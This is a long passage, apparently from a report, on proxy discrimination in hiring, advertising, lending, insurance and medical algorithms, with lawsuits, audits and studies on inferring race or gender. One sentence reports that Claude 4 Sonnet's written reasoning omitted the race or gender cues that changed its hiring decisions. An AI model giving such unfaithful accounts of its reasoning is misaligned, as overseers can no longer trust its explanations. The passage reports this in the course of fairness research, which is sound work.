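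The employer would have to pass over about 58 licensed white applicants and recommend about 58 unlicensed Black applicants, or make similar errors, to get below 0.1 bits. It could instead try to rebut the presumption, and probably would, since the licence is legally required. Rebuttal is harder when the qualification is a predicted chance of repaying a loan. The standard is also stricter than in an ordinary disparate impact case, where a legitimate business need is enough. Swisher defends shifting the burden to the firm because it has the model and the data. He presents mutual information as the right measure for proxy discrimination, not as a general measure of fairness. The electrician example counts against even that narrower claim, because the score is high although there is no proxy in the borrowed-prediction sense.

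Comparing only people with the same outcome would distinguish the two cases. Among licensed applicants, the employer recommends everyone, so race and the decision are unrelated. Among borrowers who repaid, the lender still refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B. But this comparison would depend on the outcome records, which have gaps and errors.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* instead proposes comparing models with one another. If two predict equally well, the law would favor the one with less "proxy power", meaning less reliance on features that stand in for the protected attribute. An accurate model would be legally vulnerable only if someone could produce an equally accurate one with less proxy power. Plaintiffs would have to find that alternative, and they would need the firm's data to do so. Lawmakers could add a cap on proxy power later, once courts had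 more experience.

### Three American lawsuits

American courts have so far decided which claims about proxies can go ahead, not whether a particular feature is a proxy. The most advanced case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue, so the case doesn't depend on anyone having chosen a proxy on purpose.

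In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The disability claim bears most directly on what makes a variable a proxy. The plaintiffs' amended complaint of March 2026 alleges that Workday's tools used employment gaps and medical leave (HR Dive, 2026). Employment gaps can also follow from redundancy or childcare, so they may correlate with disability without showing that an applicant is disabled.

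Workday and the plaintiffs also disagreed over whether a higher court should decide immediately if the age discrimination statute supports the disparate impact claim, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June the judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

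On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has made no finding on these arguments and has set a hearing for 9 March 2027.

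*Harper v. Sirius XM* is more directly about proxies. The complaint, filed in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, alleges that the broadcaster used software from iCIMS to screen applicants by school, employment history and zip code, and that this disproportionately excluded African Americans. Swisher describes the complaint but no ruling. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the plaintiffs allege that automated processing of homeowners' insurance claims produced racial disparities. In September 2023, a federal court in Illinois let one disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed two others, which the plaintiffs were free to file again.

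Whichever definition a court adopts, plaintiffs will need evidence of how the model treats each group. In May 2026 the judge in *Mobley* denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data, after accepting that the company's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She noted that the plaintiffs might still be able to obtain the underlying records. Swisher reports that law firms already advise employers to run such tests through their lawyers.

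## Whether the remaining data can reproduce what was removed

After someone deletes race or sex from a dataset, the other data may still reveal it, but a model doesn't necessarily use that information. For example, a CV that mentions a women's football team reveals the applicant's sex, but an employer's model might not use that line. Researchers test whether an attribute is recoverable by checking whether a model can predict it from the remaining data. They test whether a model uses that information by changing the revealing detail, keeping everything else the same, and seeing if the decision changes. The hundred weak proxies were an invented example of recovery, but researchers have also run both kinds of test on real advertising tools, language models and medical images.

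### Facebook's two audience tools

Facebook gave outsiders a rare chance to compare an algorithm with and without its sensitive inputs. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Facebook settled a year later and agreed to make a version of the tool without the sensitive inputs, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads.

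The settlement, quoted in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), barred the new tool from considering age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code, and the profile field "interested in". The tool could still consider country, region, profession and field of study, and it also used people's online behaviour. Facebook kept the original tool for other kinds of ads, so the researchers could give both tools the same list and compare the results.

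The researchers drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, varying the share of men from 0% to 100%. Each tool used each list to produce an audience of the 1% of American users most similar to the people on it, about 2.3 million people. In late 2019 they paid to show both audiences the same ad, a plain link to Google's search page, and recorded the sex and age of the people who saw it. They also made lists of voters from a single age range.

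| Source list | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |
| All aged 18–24 | Average age about 22 | Average age about 22 |
| All aged 65 or over | Average age about 63 | Average age about 57 |

Switching from an all-women list to an all-men list raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the original tool and about 86 with the new one, so deleting the inputs removed only about a tenth of the effect. In the two-district city, the postcode restored 36% of the gap in average scores. The two results are not directly comparable, because Facebook's tool selects only the closest 1% of users, and a cutoff can magnify a gap in scores.

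The source lists also made the tool unusually likely to reconstruct gender. Ten thousand women picked at random from New York's voters have little in common except their sex and their state. If online behaviour reveals sex at all, a tool that looks for people like them will find women. An employer's list would contain other patterns, such as shared professional interests, which might affect the results more than sex does.

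The researchers therefore tried a more realistic list. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users, presumably its own employees. They then showed a job ad to the Special Ad audience based on this list. Men made up 88% of the people who saw it, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%. The audience was also considerably more male than Facebook's workforce, which the company had reported was 63% male. Sapiezynski and colleagues caution that they can't tell from a single test how large the effect would be for other employers.

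Facebook also has a separate system that chooses which members of an audience see an ad, partly based on the ad's content. When the researchers showed job ads to one roughly balanced Special Ad audience, an ad for supermarket jobs went mostly to women (72%) and an ad for artificial intelligence jobs went mostly to men (66%). Deleting inputs from the audience tool does not affect this second system.

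### Facebook's audiences and race

Facebook doesn't ask users for their race, so race was not among the deleted profile fields. For race, the experiment is therefore closer to a test of removing proxies, such as zip code and school, than of removing race itself.

Facebook doesn't report the race of people who see an ad either, so the researchers relied on its estimates of audience size. They uploaded a list of 900,000 Black voters and a list of 900,000 white voters, both taken from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. One audience had an estimated reach of 397,000 people, which fell to 360,000 when the researchers excluded the list of white voters. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 people from that list. Facebook could reach 81,000 people on the list, so the audience included about 46% of them.

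| Source list and tool | Share of Black reference list included | Share of white reference list included |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters, Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters, Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters, Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters, Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The new tool was no less skewed than the old one. The researchers repeated the test with 20 separate source lists for each race. They found no significant difference between the tools for white lists, but the new tool was slightly more skewed for Black lists.

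In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang used the same approach in January 2020 and January 2021. The table shows what percentage of the voters Zang could identify in each audience were the same race as the people on the source list. An audience with no skew would match the percentage in the second column.

| Source list | No skew | Lookalike, 2020 | Special Ad, 2020 | Lookalike, 2021 | Special Ad, 2021 |
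|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 50% | 83% | 83% | 89% | 76% |
| White voters | 50% | 73% | 83% | 71% | 81% |
| Asian voters | 33% | 51% | 44% | 68% | 36% |

In 2021, the new tool reduced the skew for Black voters and removed nearly all of it for Asian voters, but it increased the skew for white voters in both years. A regulator that tested only one group could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

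Zang had no access to the algorithm and couldn't explain these differences. People's friends are one possible source of information about race. Zang cites research that, on average, white Americans' social networks are 91% white and Black Americans' networks are 83% Black. Deleting a user's zip code and school would not hide this pattern.

Both studies could identify race only for voters in North Carolina, who were a small part of these national audiences. Facebook also rounded its estimates, which matters most for small groups. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department to retire Special Ad Audiences.

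### What a CV reveals without a name

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known example from hiring. Amazon trained it on past hiring data dominated by men, and it learned to mark down terms and experiences more common among women (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026). Reuters reported in 2018 that one of these terms was "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral towards the terms they had found, but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't mark down others, and the company dropped the project.

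Language models can pick up much subtler clues. Many employers remove names from CVs before screening but leave in details such as hobbies, languages, schools and zip codes (the last two at issue in *Harper v. Sirius XM*). In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. They wrote one neutral CV for each of 100 jobs, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The qualifications stayed the same.

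The models could identify both ethnicity and gender from these details. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of a group's members without wrongly including other people. Scores across the models ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. To see which clues mattered, the researchers removed one type at a time and gave the CVs to Gemini 3 Flash.

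| Details left in the CV | Ethnicity score | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender emerged gradually from several weaker clues. The researchers always removed languages last, so they never tested what the other details revealed without them. Their results therefore don't show whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting the languages section.

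Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this with 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney. Every CV listed English as the only language, but a few sentences about community work and interests suggested that the applicant was Anglo-Australian, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and their success rate with the faintest clues ranged from 9% to 69% across models. An employer can delete a languages section automatically, but removing clues like these would mean cutting whole passages that applicants may want to include.

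Wording can reveal a person's gender even after names and gendered job titles are removed. Leininger and colleagues asked several language models to write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each profile with 40 male and female, German and Turkish names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still distinguish the CVs written for women from those written for men. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.900 for CVs by ChatGPT and 0.915 for those by Gemini. The models tended to call women "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist. For men, ChatGPT more often used the gendered equivalent, and Gemini used "Profi". The classifier did little or no better than chance at distinguishing CVs written for Turkish names from those written for German names, with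 ranking scores of 0.499 and 0.540.

In this case the applicants' qualifications were unrelated to gender, because each profile appeared with every name. The models added clues about gender to the CVs when they were given the name, so removing the name afterwards left those clues in place. An applicant who uses a language model to write a CV could avoid this problem by leaving their name out of the prompt.

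### Whether models act on the clues

Recovering an applicant's background doesn't necessarily change a model's decision. Chen and Xiao also asked their models to score the CVs out of 100, and any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points. They detected no effect on shortlisting either, but this was a weak test because the CVs met all the essential requirements and most models shortlisted everyone.

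They also showed how an audit can create the appearance of discrimination. When they made models choose between two CVs without allowing ties, one comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the models were mostly choosing whichever CV came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

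Tan and colleagues still found differences between groups when they allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders. They compared each CV with the neutral version for the same job. On average, the group that won most often had a win rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the group that won least often. When models scored CVs separately, the gap in how often groups achieved the top score for a job was 6.3 points, which is fairly large given that groups achieved it only about 30% of the time on average.

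The models agreed moderately to strongly on the order of the eight groups, with Chinese men usually at the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Chance would produce some gap between the highest and lowest groups, but it wouldn't easily explain this agreement. The gap could also reflect details relevant to the job, such as a robotics club, which might suggest technical skill. But in a further test, only the listed languages differed, and none of the jobs required a particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models tested, which job relevance can't easily explain.

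These results are compatible with the small score differences Chen and Xiao found, because a fraction of a point can decide who gets an interview when dozens of similar candidates compete for a few places. The two studies also used different models and different clues, so neither result necessarily holds for another employer's system.

The direction of the bias can vary too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised CVs, listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, although their instructions warned against discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared CVs that differed only in the applicant's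 name and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models. An employer would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it changed models.

Reading a model's explanation can't replace such tests. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and neither appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

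### Race in medical images

Medical images can reveal race even though doctors can't see it in them. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The ranking scores were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Obvious proxies couldn't account for this, since body-mass index alone scored only 0.55 and breast density 0.61.

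The researchers then cropped the images, added noise, and filtered out either fine detail or broad shapes to find out where the information about race was. Some of the filtered images no longer looked like X-rays to radiologists, but networks could still predict race from them. A hospital therefore can't hide race just by blurring or cropping its images.

These networks had been trained to predict race, so their success shows only that race is recoverable. A network trained to detect pneumonia might not use the same information. To find out, researchers would need to examine its diagnoses, or remove the information and see whether the diagnoses changed.

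### Erasing an attribute inside a model

A neural network converts an image or text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. Engineers can try to erase race from these numbers instead of from the original data. The standard method, *LEACE* (2023), makes the average representation the same for both groups while changing the numbers as little as possible. If engineers know everyone's group, they can do this by subtracting the group's average from each person's representation and adding back the overall average, much like the adjustment for missed payments described earlier. With the usual version of LEACE, they need to know people's groups only while fitting it.

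Once the averages are equal, no linear predictor can use the representation to guess someone's group better than by giving everyone the same prediction. This guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, so some information about group may remain in new data. Nonlinear models can also sometimes still identify people's groups, as a decision tree could with the adjusted postcodes in the two-district city.

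*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear erasure has another limit when the attribute is related to the outcome being predicted. Its medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In these records, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of other patients.

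Suppose a score perfectly identifies collapsed lungs, giving 1 to patients who have one and 0 to the rest. The score averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for patients without one. Erasure has to make these averages equal, which it could do by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. But then a lower score reveals a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues show that erasing an attribute across all patients always leaves a trace of it among patients with the same diagnosis if the attribute is related to the diagnosis and the representation still predicts the diagnosis linearly.

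The same would be true of a lender that erased race when default rates differed by race. If a score predicted default but had the same average for two racial groups, its average would have to differ between the groups among people who repaid, among people who defaulted, or both.

After erasure, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor could easily miss this because a test on all the X-rays detected tubes less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which might suggest that the representation revealed nothing more. The researchers found similar traces in four image models when they tested 85 pairs of facial attributes. They propose erasing only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. In the X-ray tests, this recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost through ordinary erasure. However, the representation still reveals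 whatever the diagnosis reveals about tubes.

Karvonen and Marks used a related method to change hiring decisions. They gave language models texts about Black and white people and recorded the average internal numbers for each group. The difference between these averages defines a "direction" for race. While a model read a CV, they shifted its internal numbers along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. If the averages along the direction were 2 and 6, every applicant's value would become 4. They did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

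This cut gaps in interview rates from as much as 12 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the CVs with college affiliations, although the researchers had found the race direction using separate texts that didn't mention those colleges. This is some of the strongest evidence that the models were using race, because changing the race direction should have made much less difference if they had only been responding to the colleges' prestige or location. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the direction might also contain other information that correlates with race.

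The edit had little effect on general ability in two of the four models, whose scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point. The other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks did not aim to erase every trace of race from the models, and they measured hiring decisions, not whether race could still be recovered. An employer that wants fair decisions may not need complete erasure, but a hospital that shares patient data needs to know what an outsider could still recover.

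## Whether removal narrows group gaps in credit and insurance

Because American lenders leave race and sex out of their models, researchers can study the effect of removal on real loans. Removal helps some groups and hurts others, depending on how a group's members repay compared with other borrowers who have the same credit file.

### Profits on 79,251 loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every feature the platform's model used. The model did not use race or gender. The platform recorded neither, so it estimated race with BISG and gender from first names.

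The researchers compared the lender's profits on each group. If a lender prices every loan to match its risk, and competition keeps prices down, loans to all groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group for its risk. The economist Gary Becker first proposed this test. It avoids the problem in the earlier example of two lenders, where a single cutoff for everyone produced unequal default rates, because a lender can adjust the interest rate to each borrower's risk.

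Profit was measured as the annual rate of return after defaults. A lender that lends $100 and gets back $108 a year later has earned 8%.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
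| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid rates 0.8 points higher than white borrowers, but the difference did not cover their additional defaults. Women defaulted less than men but paid almost the same rate. The platform's prices therefore favoured Black borrowers and men by the profit test.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that a cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had set some of its highest profit targets for them. The other is that men and Black borrowers might have been better at turning down expensive offers. Coots and colleagues tested this by estimating what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found similar differences between groups.

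The most likely cause was the risk model. The platform wouldn't share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own blind model on the same features. It clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Its predictions for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men were about right. The platform's prices fitted this pattern, since among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

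### Why a blind model misjudges some groups

A blind model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, and its most accurate prediction is their average default rate. Suppose that among borrowers with a particular credit file, 14% of Black borrowers and 11% of the others default. If a tenth of these borrowers are Black, the model predicts 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.3% for all of them. That is 2.7 points too low for the Black borrowers and 0.3 points too high for the others. The prediction is further off for the smaller group, which may be why the blind model looked accurate for white borrowers but not for Black ones.

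The same reasoning fits gender less well. Men and women took out similar numbers of loans, so an error for women should come with an error of about the same size for men, but the researchers found only the error for women. The missing error may be among the 17% of borrowers whose gender the platform couldn't estimate, who defaulted more often than either men or women.

Proxies make these errors smaller. In the linear model from the omitted-variable formula, deleting group membership replaces the term βs with βŝ, where ŝ is the best prediction of membership from the remaining features. If group A makes up a share p of borrowers, the average ŝ among its members is p + (1 − p)R². Deletion therefore lowers group A's average predicted risk by

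β(1 − p)(1 − R²)

and raises everyone else's by βp(1 − R²). In the two-district city, this comes to 24 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 7.7 points, the difference between group A's actual default rate of 32% and its average score of 24.3%.

Depending on the sign of β, deletion helps the group on average if membership would have raised a person's predicted risk, and hurts it if membership would have lowered that risk. Strong proxies shrink the effect, but in a linear model they can't reverse it, because R² is never more than 1.

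When a lender's model excludes sex, features that correlate with being a woman still partly reflect women's more reliable repayment. If the lender dropped those features too, it would overestimate women's risk even more. Averaging out sex, as in discrimination-free pricing, would have the same effect.

Nobody knows why Black borrowers in these data defaulted more often than others with the same credit file. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that groups may differ in how likely their members are to have friends or relatives who can lend them money in an emergency, which credit files don't record.

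### Putting race and gender back

The researchers then trained a second model that used the estimated probabilities of race and gender. Its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. Overall it was hardly better at ranking borrowers, with a score of 0.667 instead of 0.665, a difference well within the margin of error. But it would have changed who got loans:

| Borrowers | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
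|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | +1 point | About none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | About none |

On a three-year loan of $8,700 at 20.2%, an extra 0.8 percentage points costs the borrower about $3.50 a month. The change in approvals probably matters more to the people affected.

Deleting race brought Black borrowers' approval rate about 4 points closer to that of other groups and brought their interest rates closer too, but it also meant that people with the same actual risk paid different prices. People who think interest rates should follow risk will object to this. If Black borrowers default more because past discrimination left them with less to fall back on, that is a reason to prefer the blind model, though it doesn't justify overcharging women, which the model also did.

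Switching to the model that uses the protected attribute would be disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that charging different prices for equal risk could be disparate impact, so a lender could be at fault whichever model it uses. The 2026 change to Regulation B has weakened the disparate-impact claim, at least while the court challenges continue.

The audit can't detect every kind of discrimination. If the platform had rejected qualified Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, its profits would have looked normal. Errors in estimating race may also have made the differences look smaller than they were. The audit covered only one lender, although the paper cites other work in which credit scores understated risk for Black consumers and overstated it for women with poor credit.

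### Three legal regimes for gender

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, got a similar result for women from a public dataset of a global online lender. They simulated three sets of rules. The lender may collect gender and use it in the model under the first, collect it but not use it as a feature under the second, and do neither under the third. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, an account of the study from the university of two of the researchers, matches these rules with Singapore, the European Union and the United States, respectively, and puts the number of borrowers at more than 300,000.

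Banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. In one simulation, allowing the model to use gender left men's rejection rate unchanged and cut women's by 30% to 50%, so a rate of 10% would fall to between 5% and 7%. The lender's profit rose with gender included because it had been refusing women who would have repaid.

Deleting gender widened the gap between men and women in this case because gender and the other features had opposite effects on women's predicted risk. Women were better credit risks than men with the same record, but men often had stronger records, for example more work experience. Suppose women's weaker records add 5 points to their average predicted risk, and being a woman subtracts 4. A model that uses gender then rates women only 1 point riskier than men on average. If the remaining features predict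 gender with an R-squared of 0.1, a model without it subtracts only 0.4 points instead of 4, and the gap grows to 4.6.

Removing the attribute narrows the gap when the attribute and the other features shift predictions in the same direction, as they seem to have done for Black borrowers on the American platform. Whether removal helps a group can also depend on what the model predicts. In the New York census data that Höltgen and Oliver used, being a woman lowered the predicted chance of a high income, so removing sex helped women.

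Omitted-variable bias accounted for the harm in simple models such as logistic regression. In machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it to the steps around model fitting, especially how the software builds and selects features. Some features predict repayment well only in combination with gender. For example, a short work history might be a bad sign for a 40-year-old man but mean little for a 40-year-old woman who has raised children. When gender is removed, such a feature looks less useful, and the selection step may discard it. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable.

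Three remedies reduced discrimination without making gender an input:

- leaving out some of the men's records, so that the training data contain equal numbers of men and women
- repeating some of the women's records, to the same end
- choosing the model's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees, partly by how it treats women.

Each involved some trade-off with accuracy or profit. All three require records of past borrowers' gender, so a lender that isn't allowed to collect that information can't use them.

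Estimating each applicant's gender from other data reduced discrimination further, barely affected accuracy and slightly raised profit. The direction rule would predict this, because the estimate restores most of the information that deletion removed. But a feature built to predict gender is about as close a proxy as a lender could devise, and an American lender that put one in its model would risk a claim of disparate treatment under the standard that Relman Colfax applied to Upstart.

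### The Federal Reserve's search for proxies

Both studies concern what a model loses when it excludes a protected attribute. An older question is how much the remaining variables act as proxies for that attribute. The largest attempt to answer it for ordinary credit scores is the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which Congress requested in 2003. Staff matched 301,536 anonymous credit records from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, with personal details held by the Social Security Administration. Nobody had previously combined such data for a national sample.

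Commercial scoring formulas are secret, so the staff built their own, following industry practice as closely as they could. They narrowed 312 credit characteristics to 19 and used these to produce a score that ranked people from 0 to 100. None of the 19 characteristics had a correlation above 0.1 with race. Some department-store accounts had a correlation of more than 0.2 with sex, but they were weak predictors of repayment.

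On a percentile scale, Black people's average score was 28.3 points, or about one standard deviation, below that of non-Hispanic white people. Low correlations between single features and race are weak evidence that a model has no proxy for race, because many weak proxies can combine into a strong one, as the hundred weak proxies showed. The staff therefore tested the features together by refitting the model in two "race-neutral" ways. The first used only white people's records, so that no feature could gain weight by standing in for race. The second used everyone's records and included race in the fitting but ignored it in the scoring, much as Pope and Sydnor later proposed.

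Either way, the average score of Black people rose by only 0.1 points, and scores changed by 5 points or more for about 2% of all individuals. Almost all of the 28-point gap therefore came from things like missed payments and unpaid debts, which also predicted default among white borrowers, rather than from features acting as proxies for race. The staff also found little sign of proxies for sex.

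The scores were still not equally accurate for everyone. Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other people with similar scores, even after the staff allowed for estimated income and location. This agrees with the audit of the online platform, and both findings fit the formula. When the features are weak proxies for race, a blind score recovers very little of the group effect, so it underestimates the risk of the group that defaults more.

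The results for age were different. When the staff refitted the model with age held fixed, the average score of people aged 62 or over rose by 1.5 points and that of people under 30 fell by 0.4. They traced much of the change to the average age of a person's credit accounts, which served partly as a proxy for age. Unusually, the ordinary model had given this feature too little weight. Among people of the same age, a long credit history was a better sign of creditworthiness than that weight implied.

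Dropping the feature would therefore have made matters worse. It would have raised the average score of people under 30 with clean records by 5.4 points, when their scores were if anything already slightly high. It would also have made the model less accurate. Keeping the feature but using its weight from the age-neutral model nearly eliminated young people's advantage and removed about half of older people's disadvantage, with a smaller loss of accuracy. This is good evidence for using a protected attribute in training rather than deleting its proxies, although the effects were small.

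Recent immigrants' scores understated how well they repaid, because their short American credit histories made them look like much younger people. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent payments, utility bills and home-country credit records to the model, which would help identify reliable payers without using anyone's origin.

The study's reassuring result about race applies to scores built from 2003 and 2004 credit-bureau records, using a simple model with 19 features. An online lender may now use a flexible model that can combine thousands of features, including education and employment. Those features might not pass the same test.

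### Car insurance after the EU ban

The *Test-Achats* ruling, which took effect in December 2012, allows a before-and-after comparison in insurance. Young men had paid more than young women for car insurance because, on average, they made more and larger claims (Oxera, *Risk based pricing*, 2018). Being a woman lowered the expected cost, so by the direction rule the ruling should have raised women's premiums and lowered men's.

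The British comparison site Uswitch (2013) looked at quotes for more than 20,000 drivers and found that a month after the ban, average quotes had risen 8% for women and fallen 6% for men. This narrowed the gap from 14% to 2%, with men still paying more. Quotes for women aged 17 and 18 had risen 50%.

The rise for young women looks much smaller over a longer period. Newcastle University (2016) reports figures from another comparison site, GoCompare, for November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. Other factors were lowering premiums, which could have hidden part of the ban's effect, and the two sites' customers may have differed. Neither comparison isolates the ban's effect, but both show the largest increase for young women, the group whose premiums were most likely to rise when insurers stopped using sex.

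Men continued to pay more after the ban on pricing by sex. According to Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*, the average difference in Britain was £27 immediately after the ban, and it later grew. Such a gap could arise without any proxy for sex. In an article by the consumer group Which?, the head of the comparison site Quotezone attributes men's higher quotes to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. But insurers might also have given some of these features more weight because they could no longer use sex.

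Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, tried to separate these two effects. They used about 37,700 German car insurance policies from 2011, when insurers could still set premiums by sex. One model of the premiums included sex, and another left it out, as the researchers expected most insurers to do. They compared both with Pope and Sydnor's proxy-free method.

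For most drivers, leaving sex out gave nearly the same price as that method. The prices differed noticeably for young and old drivers, most of all for young women. Engine power partly explains why. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, and the correlation between power and sex was 0.31, compared with 0.15 among drivers aged 51 to 55. Proxy effects depend on both this correlation and the direct effect of sex, and both were large for young drivers. A young woman with a low-powered car would probably have kept part of her old discount through the way engine power affected her premium.

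The study simulates prices from before the ban, so it can't establish what insurers did afterward. Aseervatham and colleagues add that an insurer could easily strengthen the proxy effect by adjusting its formula. A regulator who checked only that sex was no longer an input would not notice the change.

Occupation caused the most argument in Britain. After the ban, the motoring organisation AA published an index of premiums that suggested insurers were giving more weight to occupation and other factors. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the rating agency Fitch defends this, arguing that a person's job gives some indication of their driving habits and lifestyle. Fitch also cites a 2011 survey that found no sign of insurers using occupation as a proxy for gender. But insurers could still price on a customer's sex in 2011, so they had no need for a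 proxy.

The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers about this kind of change. If builders crash more often and an insurer charges them more, mostly men will pay the higher price, which could be indirect discrimination. The firm gave the same warning about type of car. It advised that using shoe size would be unlawful outright, because shoe size would serve only as a stand-in for sex.

An insurer could use the proxy test applied to the Illinois insurers to find out whether occupation is a proxy for sex in its own prices. If adding sex to its claims model sharply reduced the extra cost estimated for builders, the insurer would be charging them partly for being men.

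Some insurers began to rely less on proxies for sex, such as occupation and engine size, by recording how customers drove. One British company, launched after the ban on pricing by sex, accepted customers of any gender if they installed a recording device. Its name, "Drive Like a Girl", drew on the stereotype that women drive more carefully, but a careful young man could now get a price he would previously have been denied because of his sex. The more of the difference in claims between men and women the driving data explains, the less of it remains for occupation or engine size to capture.

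## Whether removal narrows group gaps in medicine, criminal justice and welfare

In lending and insurance, a high predicted risk counts against the person. In medicine it usually brings help, such as a drug or a place on a transplant list, so deleting race has the opposite effect from the one it has in credit. It helps a group get treated if race had made its members look healthier than they were, and makes treatment less likely if race had made them look sicker.

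### Race in kidney and heart equations

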